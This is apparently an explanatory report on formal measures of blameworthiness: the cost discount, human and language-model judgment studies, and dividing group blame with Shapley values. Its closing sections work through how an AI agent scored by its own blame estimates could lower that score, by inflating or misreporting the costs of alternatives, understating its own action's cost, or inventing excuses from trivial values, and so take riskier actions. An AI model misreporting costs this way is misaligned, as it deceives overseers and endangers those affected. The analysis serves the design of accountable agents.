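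If this explanation is right, we should find that people compare the cost with what is at stake for others. A cost that excuses Rose for taking someone's parking space might not excuse her for blocking an ambulance. This pattern would support replacing a fixed N with a cost parameter that grows with the harm, as in the version based on Scheffler's multiplier. Kovacevic and colleagues varied only the effort, so their data cannot confirm this prediction.

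There is also contrary evidence. Kovacevic and colleagues report that Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, argue that the difficulty of finding out does not excuse an agent who did not try. Their two experiments were based on the case of Jewell, a man who transported a suitcase for drug traffickers and deliberately avoided looking inside. Perhaps people accept the effort of finding out as an excuse for parking in the wrong place but not for helping to smuggle drugs.

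### Difficult driving situations

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found a much larger effect, but they varied difficulty rather than cost. Their participants read short stories in which a human or an automated driver makes a mistake and crashes. The first study, with 198 participants, used simple and complex situations. The second, with 317, added novel situations, which drivers rarely meet. Each participant in the second study read five stories of one kind and rated the driver's blame and the difficulty of the situation. The table gives the average totals over the five stories.

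| Situation | Difficulty | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 189 | 367 |
| Novel | 236 | 306 |
| Complex | 275 | 234 |

Blame falls by about 1.6 standard deviations from simple to complex situations, which is a very large effect for a psychological experiment. But this fall could occur without the cost discount, because careful driving is less likely to prevent a crash in a complex situation. Suppose a mistake makes a crash certain, while careful driving would have left a 0.1 chance of a crash in a simple situation and a 0.5 chance in a complex one. The probability difference is then 0.9 in the simple situation and 0.5 in the complex one, so the degree of blameworthiness falls by almost half even if the cost of careful driving is the same in both. To test the discount, an experiment would have to make careful driving more tiring or more dangerous for the driver without making it less effective.

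Difficulty also does not explain why participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Participants thought the same situations were harder for the machines, which should have led them to blame the machines less. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their data cannot show whether this is so. An artificial agent that used the average human verdict to choose N might therefore need a different value of N than a person in the same position would.

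People sometimes blame an agent who could have done little to prevent the harm. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, a driver who has been supervising an automated car for a long time needs time to understand the situation before taking over, and an emergency may not allow enough. If we consider only the moment of the crash, such a driver has no effective alternative, so the degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. People who blame the driver may be thinking of an earlier choice, such as relying on the automation or looking at a phone. If so, they still consider the driver's capacity to avoid the crash, but they judge it at the time of that earlier choice.

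### The chance of preventing the outcome

Measuring the cost discount requires separating it from the probability difference, and people do not always treat probability as the formula does. Kovacevic and colleagues tested this with a variant of Rose's story that had two cases. In her experience, the parking space was never reserved in the first case and was reserved 90 per cent of the time in the second. She therefore believed the chance of taking a space that someone else needed was close to 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The formula would make her almost blameless in the first case and highly blameworthy in the second.

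Participants held agents responsible somewhat more often when the harm was probable, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that participants may have overestimated the risk in the improbable version. All participants knew that the space had been reserved, which may have made the risk seem more obvious than it was. The result gives no support to a measure that multiplies blame by probability, though it does not show that probability is irrelevant.

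Their results on ignorance fit better. In a study with 150 participants, participants judged that agents who could easily have found out about the harm but chose not to were about as responsible as agents who knew, and much more responsible than agents who had no way of knowing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the doctor who did not read the drug warnings gives the same result.

Other experiments show that people care whether the agent made a difference. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) builds on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with a model that combines whether an agent actually made a difference with how important the agent seemed before anyone acted. An experiment that varied both factors supported the model. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants blamed the first of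 two agents less if they thought the victim would probably have died without him, but there was no such relationship for the second agent.

The probability difference also leaves out things that matter to people when they assign blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to make money by hacking into bank accounts, which it does. Participants thought the user and the system had made about the same difference to the outcome, but on a blame scale from 0 to 100, they gave the user an average of 87 and the system 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the system as acting under the user's control. In the formula's terms, participants may have thought that the system had no real option of refusing, or that refusing would have been costly for it. The experiment cannot distinguish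 these explanations from the simpler one that people blame whoever had the idea.

### Judgments by language models

A designer who cannot run experiments with people might ask a language model how much blame an agent deserves. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, asked three language models to assign responsibility to agents who had worked together on a task. The models' answers depended mostly on how much each agent had actually done, while people's answers also depended on how hard the agents had tried and how hard they could have tried. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, extended the comparison to ten models from three companies and found that the models differed from people when the task failed, which is when we assign blame, rather than when it succeeded.

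The human results support comparing what agents did with what they could have done, but they do not establish that blame falls as the cost of the alternative rises. In the formula, an agent that could have tried much harder had an alternative that was more likely to succeed, which increases the probability difference and therefore blame. But trying harder would also have taken more effort, which counts as a cost and reduces blame. An agent with a lot of effort to spare can therefore be either more or less blameworthy, depending on N.

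Yu and colleagues tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The best model chose the same level, from four options, as two psychology experts 58 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, to detect, for example, whether an agent in a story was obliged to prevent the harm. They then changed the activity in the direction the classifier had found, to test whether the model's judgment changed as psychological theory predicts.

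Changes related to intention and obligation had the most consistent effects, and those related to controllability (the practical capacity to prevent the outcome) had the fewest. Much larger models may behave differently, and cost was not among the five factors Yu and colleagues studied. But if a model's judgment hardly responds to whether an agent could have prevented a harm, we should not expect it to correctly weigh the cost of preventing it.

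### A straight line or a threshold

The data do not favour either a linear discount or a threshold, because Kovacevic and colleagues compared only two levels of effort, and a straight line, a curve and a sudden drop can all pass through two points. They note that some philosophers set a threshold of effort above which we can no longer expect an agent to find something out, and they think ordinary people reason similarly. Their results are compatible with this, but also with a gradual decline. A five-point scale also makes the shape harder to infer, because the step from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" may not represent the same amount of responsibility as the next step.

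Franklin and colleagues compared simple, novel and complex situations. For every 10 points of additional difficulty, blame fell by about 13 points between simple and novel situations and by about 18 between novel and complex ones. If difficulty were a cost, this would suggest that blame falls faster as cost rises. But the stories also differ in other ways, and three averages are too few to establish the shape of the relationship.

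Average blame can also fall gradually as cost rises even if every participant applies a threshold. Suppose each participant has a limit on how much an agent must sacrifice, and blames the agent fully if prevention would have cost less than that limit and not at all otherwise. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, then 70 per cent of participants have a limit above 30. When waiting is the scheduling agent's only alternative and costs it 30, these participants assign it the full degree of 0.6 and the rest assign it 0. The average is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the same value the linear discount gives at N = 100. The two also agree at every other cost up to 100.

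In both experiments, each participant saw only one level of effort or difficulty, so we cannot tell whether individuals have limits of this kind. Testing this would require asking the same person about several costs while keeping the probabilities and the harm fixed. Someone who discounts linearly would blame the agent a little less with each increase in cost, while someone with a limit would not change their judgment until the cost passed it. Repeating the questions with a more serious harm would show whether the slope or the limit depends on the severity of the harm.

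## Blame for groups and the cost of coordinating

When many agents cause a harm together, each may be able to say truthfully that it would have happened anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this with a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If at least ten overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. They all overfish, and by the end of the year there are no fish left.

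A single fisherman makes a difference only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. Even if each of the others had only a 0.2 chance of overfishing, the chance of exactly nine doing so would be about 0.0017, and his degree of blameworthiness could be no higher. If overfishing is more likely, the figure is far smaller. We also cannot replace his beliefs with better ones, as we could for the doctor who had not read the drug warnings, because the fisherman's prediction was correct. Each fisherman is therefore almost blameless, although the group is clearly to blame.

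### What the group could have brought about

To solve this, Friedenberg and Halpern ask what the fishermen could have done together and what it would have cost them. They might have persuaded politicians to limit catches, or installed sensors to monitor how much each man caught. The fishermen would deserve a lot of blame if they could easily have reached an agreement, but little if they all spoke different languages and had no way to communicate, because coordinating would then have been nearly impossible.

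A causal model of every conversation and vote that might have led to an agreement would be far too complicated, so Friedenberg and Halpern leave these steps out and represent only their results. Each feasible attempt to coordinate leads to a new epistemic state. If the fishermen install sensors, for example, the new state might assign each of them a lower probability of overfishing. The new state can also reflect side effects. A boat trip meant to make the fishermen feel responsible for the lake might also pollute it and affect the fish.

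The definition then compares two epistemic states instead of two actions. Let E₁ be the actual one, E₂ one that the group G could have brought about, and φ the outcome. The probability difference, δ(E₁, E₂, φ), is now how much more likely φ is in E₁ than in E₂, or 0 if it is not more likely. Group blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

δ(E₁, E₂, φ) × [N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)] / N,

and the group's overall degree is the largest of these values over every E₂ that it could have reached at a finite cost. The discount is the same as for individuals, but c(G, E) now has two parts: the cost of the cheapest way for the group to bring about E, and the expected cost of what its members then do. For a single agent that can choose its action without any extra cost of deciding, the definition gives the same result as the individual formula.

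Suppose sensors would have reduced each fisherman's chance of overfishing to 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that ten or more overfish would then have fallen from almost 1 to about 0.03, so δ is 0.97. If using sensors would have cost the fishermen 20 more than they actually incurred, their degree of blameworthiness at N = 100 is 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.78. If language barriers had raised the extra cost to 95, their degree of blameworthiness would be only 0.05.

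Representing only the results keeps the model manageable, but someone still has to estimate what it would have cost a hundred people to agree on sensors and how well the sensors would have worked. The group's blame depends largely on these estimates, and there may be little evidence for them if nobody tried to coordinate.

Friedenberg and Halpern also require monotonicity, which means that a group is never less blameworthy than any smaller group within it. They reason that whatever a few fishermen could have done alone, they could also have done as part of a larger group. But the cost function does not guarantee monotonicity. Suppose ten fishermen could have spent 10 to impose fines that would have made an eleventh spend 40 on more selective nets. The extra cost is 10 for the ten but 50 for all eleven, because a group's cost includes only what its own members spend. If δ is 0.9 and N is 100,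 the ten have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.81 and the eleven only 0.45. To satisfy monotonicity, we could give every group the highest degree of any group within it, which would raise the eleven to 0.81.

It is also unclear what a group's epistemic state would be. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using either the beliefs of one member or those that society would expect a reasonable person to have. The same choice arises for the cost function. The definition works with any of these, but we have to say which we use, because a fisherman who thinks sensors would be cheap will find the group more blameworthy than one who thinks they would be expensive.

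### Dividing the blame among the members

To get from the group's degree to a degree for each member, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents does not change anyone's share.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation.

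Efficiency applies only to the full set of agents. Five fishermen who could have achieved nothing without the others have a group degree of blameworthiness of 0, but each can still bear a share of the blame based on what all hundred could have done.

The game theorist H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms. If there are n agents and gb(G) is the blameworthiness of group G, agent j's share is

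Σ (|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n! × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum runs over all groups G that contain j, and |G| is the number of agents in G. We can think of the agents as joining the group one at a time in a random order. The share is the average amount by which j's arrival raises the group's blameworthiness, and the factorials give the probability that j arrives to complete a particular group G. Because the group's degree never falls when someone joins, no share is negative.

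At N = 100, the scheduling agent alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.42 for an interruption, because it could have waited until night. Suppose the operator alone has a degree of 0.27, because he could have blocked some daytime jobs. Together they could have prevented any interruption by moving the bookings to a spare system, at a joint extra cost of 20. Their group degree is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agent adds 0.42 if it joins first and 0.64 − 0.27 = 0.37 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.395. The operator's share is the average of 0.27 and 0.22, or 0.245. The shares add up to 0.64, as efficiency requires.

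If all hundred fishermen are alike, the symmetry axiom gives them equal shares, so a group degree of 0.78 leaves each of them with 0.0078. Even if the group were fully blameworthy, each share would be only 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern began by calling it problematic that each fisherman's degree is almost 0, but dividing the group's blame still leaves it almost 0. An artificial agent in a fisherman's position that considered only its own share would hardly be deterred from overfishing.

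The law sometimes avoids this result through joint and several liability, which lets the injured party recover all the damages from any one defendant. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that this might suggest that each defendant is fully blameworthy. They find it more reasonable to think that penalties depend on more than blame, and that blameworthiness matters when the defendant who paid tries to recover money from the others. But a share is useful mainly for dividing a fixed total, such as a bill for damages. If we want to know how seriously a fisherman should take his part in killing the fish, the group's degree of 0.78 seems at least as relevant as his 0.0078.

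### The committee vote

Friedenberg and Halpern apply their definition to a committee of seven whose members all want a bill to pass. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote no, so it fails.

The first member, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 0.6 chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise each of these chances by 5n percentage points by applying social pressure, at a cost of 100 × n. If she was one of those n members, she could also change her own vote to yes at an additional cost of 2,000.

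On these beliefs, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing. If all seven members had applied pressure, the other six would each have voted yes with probability 0.95, and the bill would have passed with probability 0.998. The difference is 0.453, and the pressure would have cost 700. Friedenberg and Halpern do not say which value of N they used, but N = 5,000 reproduces all the results they print for the committee. The group's degree of blameworthiness is then

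0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.453 × 0.86 = 0.390.

The first member's share of the blame is 0.073. The second member held the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost only 500, so her share is 0.120. The group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.390 in both cases, because its best alternative does not include changing either vote. With everyone applying pressure, one more certain vote would have raised the chance of passing by only 0.002.

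The lower cost matters in smaller groups, which can apply less pressure. The table shows how much each of the two women adds to a group of other members at N = 5,000. These figures do not appear in Friedenberg and Halpern's paper, but their averages match the shares it gives.

| Other members already in the group | Degree without her | She adds, if changing her vote costs 2,000 | She adds, if changing her vote costs 500 |
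|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| **Average (her share)** | | **0.073** | **0.120** |

When the group includes four or more others, she adds the same amount whatever her vote would have cost, because pressure alone is the better option. Her share is higher at a cost of 500 only because of what she could have done by herself or with up to three others.

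Friedenberg and Halpern also vary the first member's beliefs and, in one case, her vote. They present each variation as a different member of the committee:

| Variation | Group's degree | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Pressure from n members adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure from n members costs 150 × n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Others start with a 0.4 chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
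| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Weaker pressure lowers the group's degree, because the group had less power to get the bill passed. But it raises the member's share from 0.073 to 0.079, because her contribution matters more when her colleagues can achieve less without her. With two others in the group, she adds 0.086 instead of 0.077. With all six, she adds 0.026 instead of 0.003, because their pressure no longer makes the bill almost certain to pass. Raising the cost of pressure lowers both the group's degree and her share. At a cost of 150 per member, the group's best alternative is for only six members to apply pressure, because a seventh would cost more than the extra effect is worth.

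The last row of the second table shows that a member who votes yes is still blameworthy to some degree, because she could have put pressure on the others. The group's degree of blameworthiness is also lower in this case because the bill already has one certain vote and is less likely to fail.

Each share depends on that member's own beliefs, so efficiency does not guarantee that the shares add up to the group's degree of blame. The six shares that Friedenberg and Halpern print add up to 0.487, which is more than the group's degree on the first member's beliefs, even without the seventh member's share. To divide a single total, we have to use one set of beliefs for everyone. On the first member's beliefs, she gets 0.073 and each of the others gets 0.053. The two who voted yes also get 0.053 because she did not know how they would vote.

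The choice of N affects how blame is divided among the members as well as the group's total. At N = 3,000, pressure from all seven members gives 0.453 × 2,300/3,000 = 0.348. Pressure from six gives 0.352, so the group's degree is about 0.35 instead of 0.39. The first member's share falls to 0.051, almost the same as the 0.050 that each of her colleagues gets on her beliefs. The second member's share falls only to 0.097. Lowering N to 3,000 therefore reduces the group's blame by about a tenth but removes nearly all of the additional blame that the first member bears for her own vote.

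### Whether group blame can be divided

The axioms assume that blame for a group can be divided. The philosopher D. E. Cooper, in *Collective Responsibility* (1968), points out that we blame nations, towns, clubs and married couples as well as individuals. Friedenberg and Halpern report his argument that we cannot always divide such responsibility among the members. He compares it to the flavour of a stew, which depends on how the ingredients combine, so no single ingredient is responsible for a particular proportion of it. Friedenberg and Halpern think Cooper would reject efficiency in such cases.

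We cannot answer this objection with the Shapley value, because it gives a division for any group, whether or not that division is meaningful. If two people both had to act to prevent a harm, it assigns each half of the blame, but we could equally say that both are to blame for all of it. R. S. Downie, in *Collective Responsibility* (1969), replies to Cooper that in one sense we cannot analyse a collective's responsibility in terms of its members, but that this is not moral responsibility. On that view, the group's degree of blameworthiness would only be a step towards judging individuals, and we would still need a reason to think that the Shapley value gives each person the correct share.

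Friedenberg and Halpern's definition applies to the fishermen even if they do not form a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a collective agent when its behaviour can be predicted by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. A hundred fishermen who ruin their own lake would probably fail this test, but Friedenberg and Halpern blame them because they did not act together.

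Efficiency also faces a practical objection. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of agents that make a series of decisions, and they divide blame for the difference between the team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved. They want an agent's blame not to rise when the agent switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others are doing. They prove that no method can satisfy this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and the rule that agents who make no difference get no blame. The Shapley value satisfies the other three, so it must sometimes increase an agent's blame when the agent switches to such a policy.

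To see how this can happen, suppose the scheduling agent knows that the operator will neglect to prepare the booking system. It can run the job on the usual server, with a 0.8 chance of an interruption that good preparation would have reduced to 0. Or it can use an old server, where the chance is 0.7 whether or not the operator prepares anything. If we ignore costs, the shares are:

| The agent's choice | Chance of an interruption | Agent's share | Operator's share |
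|---|---|---|---|
| Usual server | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Old server | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The old server is safer, given what the operator will do, but using it makes the agent's share of the blame seven times as large. The operator could have prevented the interruption by himself on the usual server, whereas on the old server he and the agent would both have had to act differently, so they split the blame. An agent that chose the action with the smallest Shapley share would therefore use the usual server and accept a higher risk of interrupting the hospital's bookings. The individual formula ranks the two actions correctly, giving the agent a degree of blameworthiness of 0.1 for using the usual server and 0 for using the old one.

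Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation in which two agents control one moving figure and the second can override the first. The second agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it planned with a correct model of the first. When they instead blamed each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, a correct model did give the lowest blame. But this method failed in another simulation, where four agents moved through a graph and at least two had to change their behaviour for the team to do better. No agent could have improved the result alone, so none got any blame, as with the fishermen. Total Shapley blame stayed the same however many agents had to coordinate.

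A proposed compromise, average participation, takes the loss that each subgroup could have avoided, divides it equally among the subgroup's members who can make a difference to some group, and then averages over all subgroups. It satisfies a weaker version of the condition about better policies, but it usually distributes less than the full amount of blame, and in the simulation it distributed much less as more agents had to coordinate. A designer may therefore have to choose between accounting for all of the blame and giving each agent a reason to act well when others do not.

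### Adding up the members' costs

Because a group's cost is the sum of its members' costs, it does not reflect how the cost is divided among them. Cao and Naumov, who also add up members' costs, discuss this problem. If a million people could have followed a rule for a total of $1,999,999, each would have paid less than $2 on average, and it seems reasonable to blame them for breaking it. But if one person would have had to pay $1,000,000 and each of the others $1, the total would be the same, so the group would be equally blameworthy under both Cao and Naumov's definition and Friedenberg and Halpern's. Averaging the costs would not distinguish the two cases either.

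If everyone had to cooperate to follow the rule, the Shapley value gives the person facing the largest cost the same share of blame as everyone else. Every smaller group has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, so each person adds to the degree only when joining last, and each adds the same amount. At N = 4,000,000, with a probability difference of 1, the group's degree is about 0.5, and all one million people get an equal share of it, whether they would have lost $1,000,000 or $1.

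This conflicts with Friedenberg and Halpern's view that a committee member ought to be more blameworthy if changing her vote is less costly for her. The Shapley value gives that result for the committee because small groups have several options, and it is sometimes best for her to change her vote. It cannot do so when only the full group can prevent the outcome, because the formula depends on individual costs only through the group's total. Members with low costs are then blamed less because someone else's cost is high.

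One response is to count side payments as a way of coordinating. If the others could have contributed $1 each to compensate the person with the large bill, everyone would have paid about $2, and the excuse would no longer be convincing. Organizing a million payments would itself be a coordination cost. If such payments were impossible, we could set a separate limit on each person's sacrifice, so that the group is not blamed for rejecting an alternative that would have ruined one of its members.

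Counting gains as negative costs causes a similar problem. In Cao and Naumov's example, Alice and Bob could have prevented an outcome together, but doing so would have cost Alice $1,000,000 and earned Bob the same amount. The total cost is zero, yet Cao and Naumov doubt that we should blame the pair for refusing, so they do not allow negative costs. This restriction would not fix Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, which subtracts the cost of the group's actual actions. If Bob's current action costs him $1,000,000 and the alternative would cost him nothing, his saving cancels out Alice's loss even though no cost is negative.

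Cao and Naumov also consider dividing blame according to cost, so that the member who could have cooperated more cheaply bears more of it. They reject this because there may be two ways to prevent the outcome, one costing Alice $2 and Bob $5, and the other costing Alice $5 and Bob $2. The Shapley value handles this case by assigning each of them half the blame. But it also assigns each of them half if the only way to prevent the outcome costs Alice $2 and Bob $5, for the same reason as in the case of the million people.

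### When no single agent could prevent the outcome

Definitions that require an agent to have had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome can leave a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives the example of clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, both a clemency board and the governor must support clemency to stop an execution. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible under such a definition, because neither could have stopped the execution alone. The gap remains even if one decides before the other.

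The board and the governor could have saved the prisoner together, so if coordinating would have cost nothing, their degree of group blameworthiness is 1. If each was certain to refuse whatever the other did, each gets a share of 0.5. If instead the governor would have granted clemency with probability 0.6 had the board supported it, the board alone could have reduced the chance of an execution by 0.6. Its share then rises to 0.8, and the governor's falls to 0.2. This seems sensible, since the board's refusal prevented a decision that might well have saved the prisoner.

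In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. Each can choose red, white or blue. They forget to coordinate, appear in three different colours and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match alone. If we treat all colours as equally likely for everyone, no one could even have reduced the risk alone, so the individual formula gives each of them 0. Together they could have reduced the chance of disqualification from 4/9 to 0. If coordinating would have cost nothing, Ann's share of the blame is 0.26, and Bob and Charles each get 0.09. Ann's share is larger because every matching pair has to include her. Without her, Bob and Charles could only have reduced the chance to 1/3, by choosing different colours.

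Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, propose another way to close such gaps. Three factories, A, B and C, each decide in turn whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. A does not dump, but B and C do. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because C might have dumped anyway. By the time C decided, the fish were already doomed. The usual approach would be to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, which is B and C together. Jiang and Naumov object that this lets the two blame each other.

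Jiang and Naumov instead ask who could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any deaths. If B had held back, C could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if it killed them. They therefore call B "second-order" responsible. If we keep repeating this step, we always find someone responsible, provided that each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what earlier agents did. With n agents, we never need to go beyond the nth order.

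This makes a particular agent accountable, but it excuses C completely, although C also dumped enough pollutant to kill the fish. Suppose A was certain not to dump, neither B nor C would have held back because the other did, and coordinating had no cost. Friedenberg and Halpern's method would then give B and C half of the blame each. That is reasonable if B and C could have made an agreement beforehand. If they had no way to contact each other, the coordination cost would be high and both shares would be small. Jiang and Naumov's method cannot make this distinction, because it depends only on what an agent could have guaranteed, not on probabilities or costs.

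### Shapley shares without action costs

Mu and Najib also use the Shapley value, but they leave the cost of acting out of the degree of responsibility. In their main example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they will certainly crash. If they brake, the first vehicle has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. A crash happens only if neither stops, so the chance of a crash when both brake is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

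Suppose neither brakes. Each subgroup's value is the lowest chance of a crash that the vehicles outside it could have achieved:

| Vehicles that keep to not braking | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first vehicle adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins an empty group and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins the second vehicle. Its degree of responsibility is the average of the two, 0.64. The second vehicle's degree is 0.24. The first bears more responsibility because it was more likely to be able to stop. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided.

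Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives the same shares if braking and coordinating cost nothing. It measures how much a group could have reduced the risk by changing its behaviour while the others carried on as they were. The first vehicle could have reduced the risk by 0.8 alone, the second by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. Averaging each vehicle's added reduction over the two orders in which they can join the group again gives 0.64 and 0.24. In cost-free cases like this, adding up the harm that agents contribute by keeping to their behaviour gives the same result as adding up the harm they could have prevented by changing it.

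The methods diverge once braking has a cost. Suppose braking costs the first vehicle 50 and the second nothing, and N is 100. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, the first vehicle's individual degree falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the second's is still 0.4. The degree for both together falls to 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, so each vehicle's share is 0.22. Mu and Najib's degrees would still be 0.64 and 0.24.

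Costs do affect how Mu and Najib's agents behave, because an agent's utility is its payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. A vehicle that loses a lot by braking may therefore accept more responsibility, but the loss does not make it any less responsible, so it could not lower its measured responsibility by exaggerating the cost of braking. The disadvantage is that the degree does not reflect whether a vehicle failed to brake because its passengers were in a hurry or because stopping would have killed them.

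## How an AI could make its alternatives look costly

Cost inflation means making alternatives appear, or become, more costly than they need to be, so that measured blame falls. For example, Mu and Najib's vehicles could lower their scores by exaggerating the cost of braking, under a definition that discounts blame by cost. An agent has an incentive to do this if someone scores or restricts it according to its blame and calculates that blame from the agent's own estimates. The agent gains nothing if the hospital's engineers enter all the costs, or if nobody acts on the score.

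A designer could use the score as a limit. For example, the scheduling agent might have to choose the least costly action whose degree of blameworthiness for an interruption is at most 0.3. Or the designer could use it as a penalty, so that the agent minimizes the action's true cost plus 150 times its degree of blameworthiness. The table shows what happens at N = 100 if the agent falsely reports that waiting until night costs 90 instead of 30:

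| Action | Chance of interruption | Blame, true costs | Blame, false report | Cost plus penalty, true costs | Cost plus penalty, false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.285 | 63 | 42.75 |
| Ask operator first | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.045 | 38.75 | 11.75 |
| Wait until night | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Under the limit, an honest agent asks the operator, because running the job at once is too blameworthy. The false report lowers the blameworthiness of running the job below 0.3, so the agent runs it, and the chance of an interruption rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under the penalty, an honest agent waits. After the false report, the agent asks instead, because asking is blameworthy only in comparison with waiting, and the report makes waiting look very costly. The chance of an interruption rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

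### Agents that minimize their own responsibility

Researchers have already proposed agents that choose actions by anticipating their own responsibility. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, argue that any ethical artificial agent should be able to do this, so that it can avoid exposing itself and others to blame and sanctions. They provide algorithms for calculating responsibility. In their example, a robot decides in the morning and again in the afternoon whether to water a plant, and it may rain. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies. The robot is then "passively" responsible, because it could have prevented the plant's death by choosing differently in the same weather.

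Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, extend this approach to agents with several values, some more important than others. Their example is a robot that has five cleaning jobs in a shopping centre, where a customer may get in its way. The robot works out the worst responsibility it could incur under each strategy, then picks the strategy whose worst case is least bad. They prove that minimizing passive responsibility in this way is the same as minimizing the worst possible regret.

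Under one definition, an agent has a "weak excuse" for rejecting an alternative if its own strategy would have done better than the alternative in at least one possible situation. An agent that minimizes only its inexcusable responsibility can choose any strategy that is not dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

These definitions contain no costs for an agent to inflate, but it may still be able to create excuses. Suppose the scheduling agent cares most about keeping the booking system running, then about finishing the job today, and least about not disturbing the operator. If there is ample capacity and the operator would approve the job, running it at once satisfies all three values. Waiting would leave the job unfinished today, and asking would disturb the operator. The agent therefore has a weak excuse for rejecting both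 alternatives, even though running the job has a 0.8 chance of causing an interruption.

This works because the excuse doesn't depend on how likely each situation is. Even a trivial value can create an excuse if the agent's preferred action satisfies it and the alternative does not. Parker and colleagues' robot would be safer in this respect if it ignored excuses and minimized its passive responsibility. In the scheduling example, an agent following that rule would wait, because no other action could have prevented an interruption that waiting allows.

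### False figures and missing options

The simplest way to lower blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is to overstate the cost of an alternative. But the degree of blameworthiness is a maximum over all alternatives, so overstating one cost lowers it only until another alternative gives the maximum. As the reported cost of waiting rises from 30 to 52.5, the scheduling agent's degree for running the job falls from 0.42 to 0.285. Beyond that point, asking gives the maximum, and exaggerating the cost of waiting further has no effect.

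To get below 0.285, the agent also has to lie about asking. Which lie works best depends on how we choose N. The table compares a fixed N with one set to 1.25 times the highest reported cost:

| Reported costs | Blame at N = 100 | Blame at N = 1.25 × highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| True costs (waiting 30, asking 5) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Waiting 90, asking 5 | 0.285 | 0.287 |
| Waiting 30, asking 30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
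| Waiting 90, asking 90 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the right-hand column, overstating the cost of waiting makes the agent slightly more blameworthy. Under this rule, waiting contributes 0.12 whenever it has the highest cost, but overstating its cost raises N, which makes the cost of asking count for less. To lower its blame, the agent must exaggerate the cost of asking instead, which would not help at N = 100, where waiting determines the blame.

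The agent can also understate the cost of the action it took. If it incurs a penalty of 10 for running the job without asking and leaves this out, its degree of blameworthiness at N = 100 falls from 0.48 to 0.42. This can make every alternative look more costly by comparison, but by no more than the true cost of the action, so an agent whose action cost nothing can't lower its blameworthiness this way.

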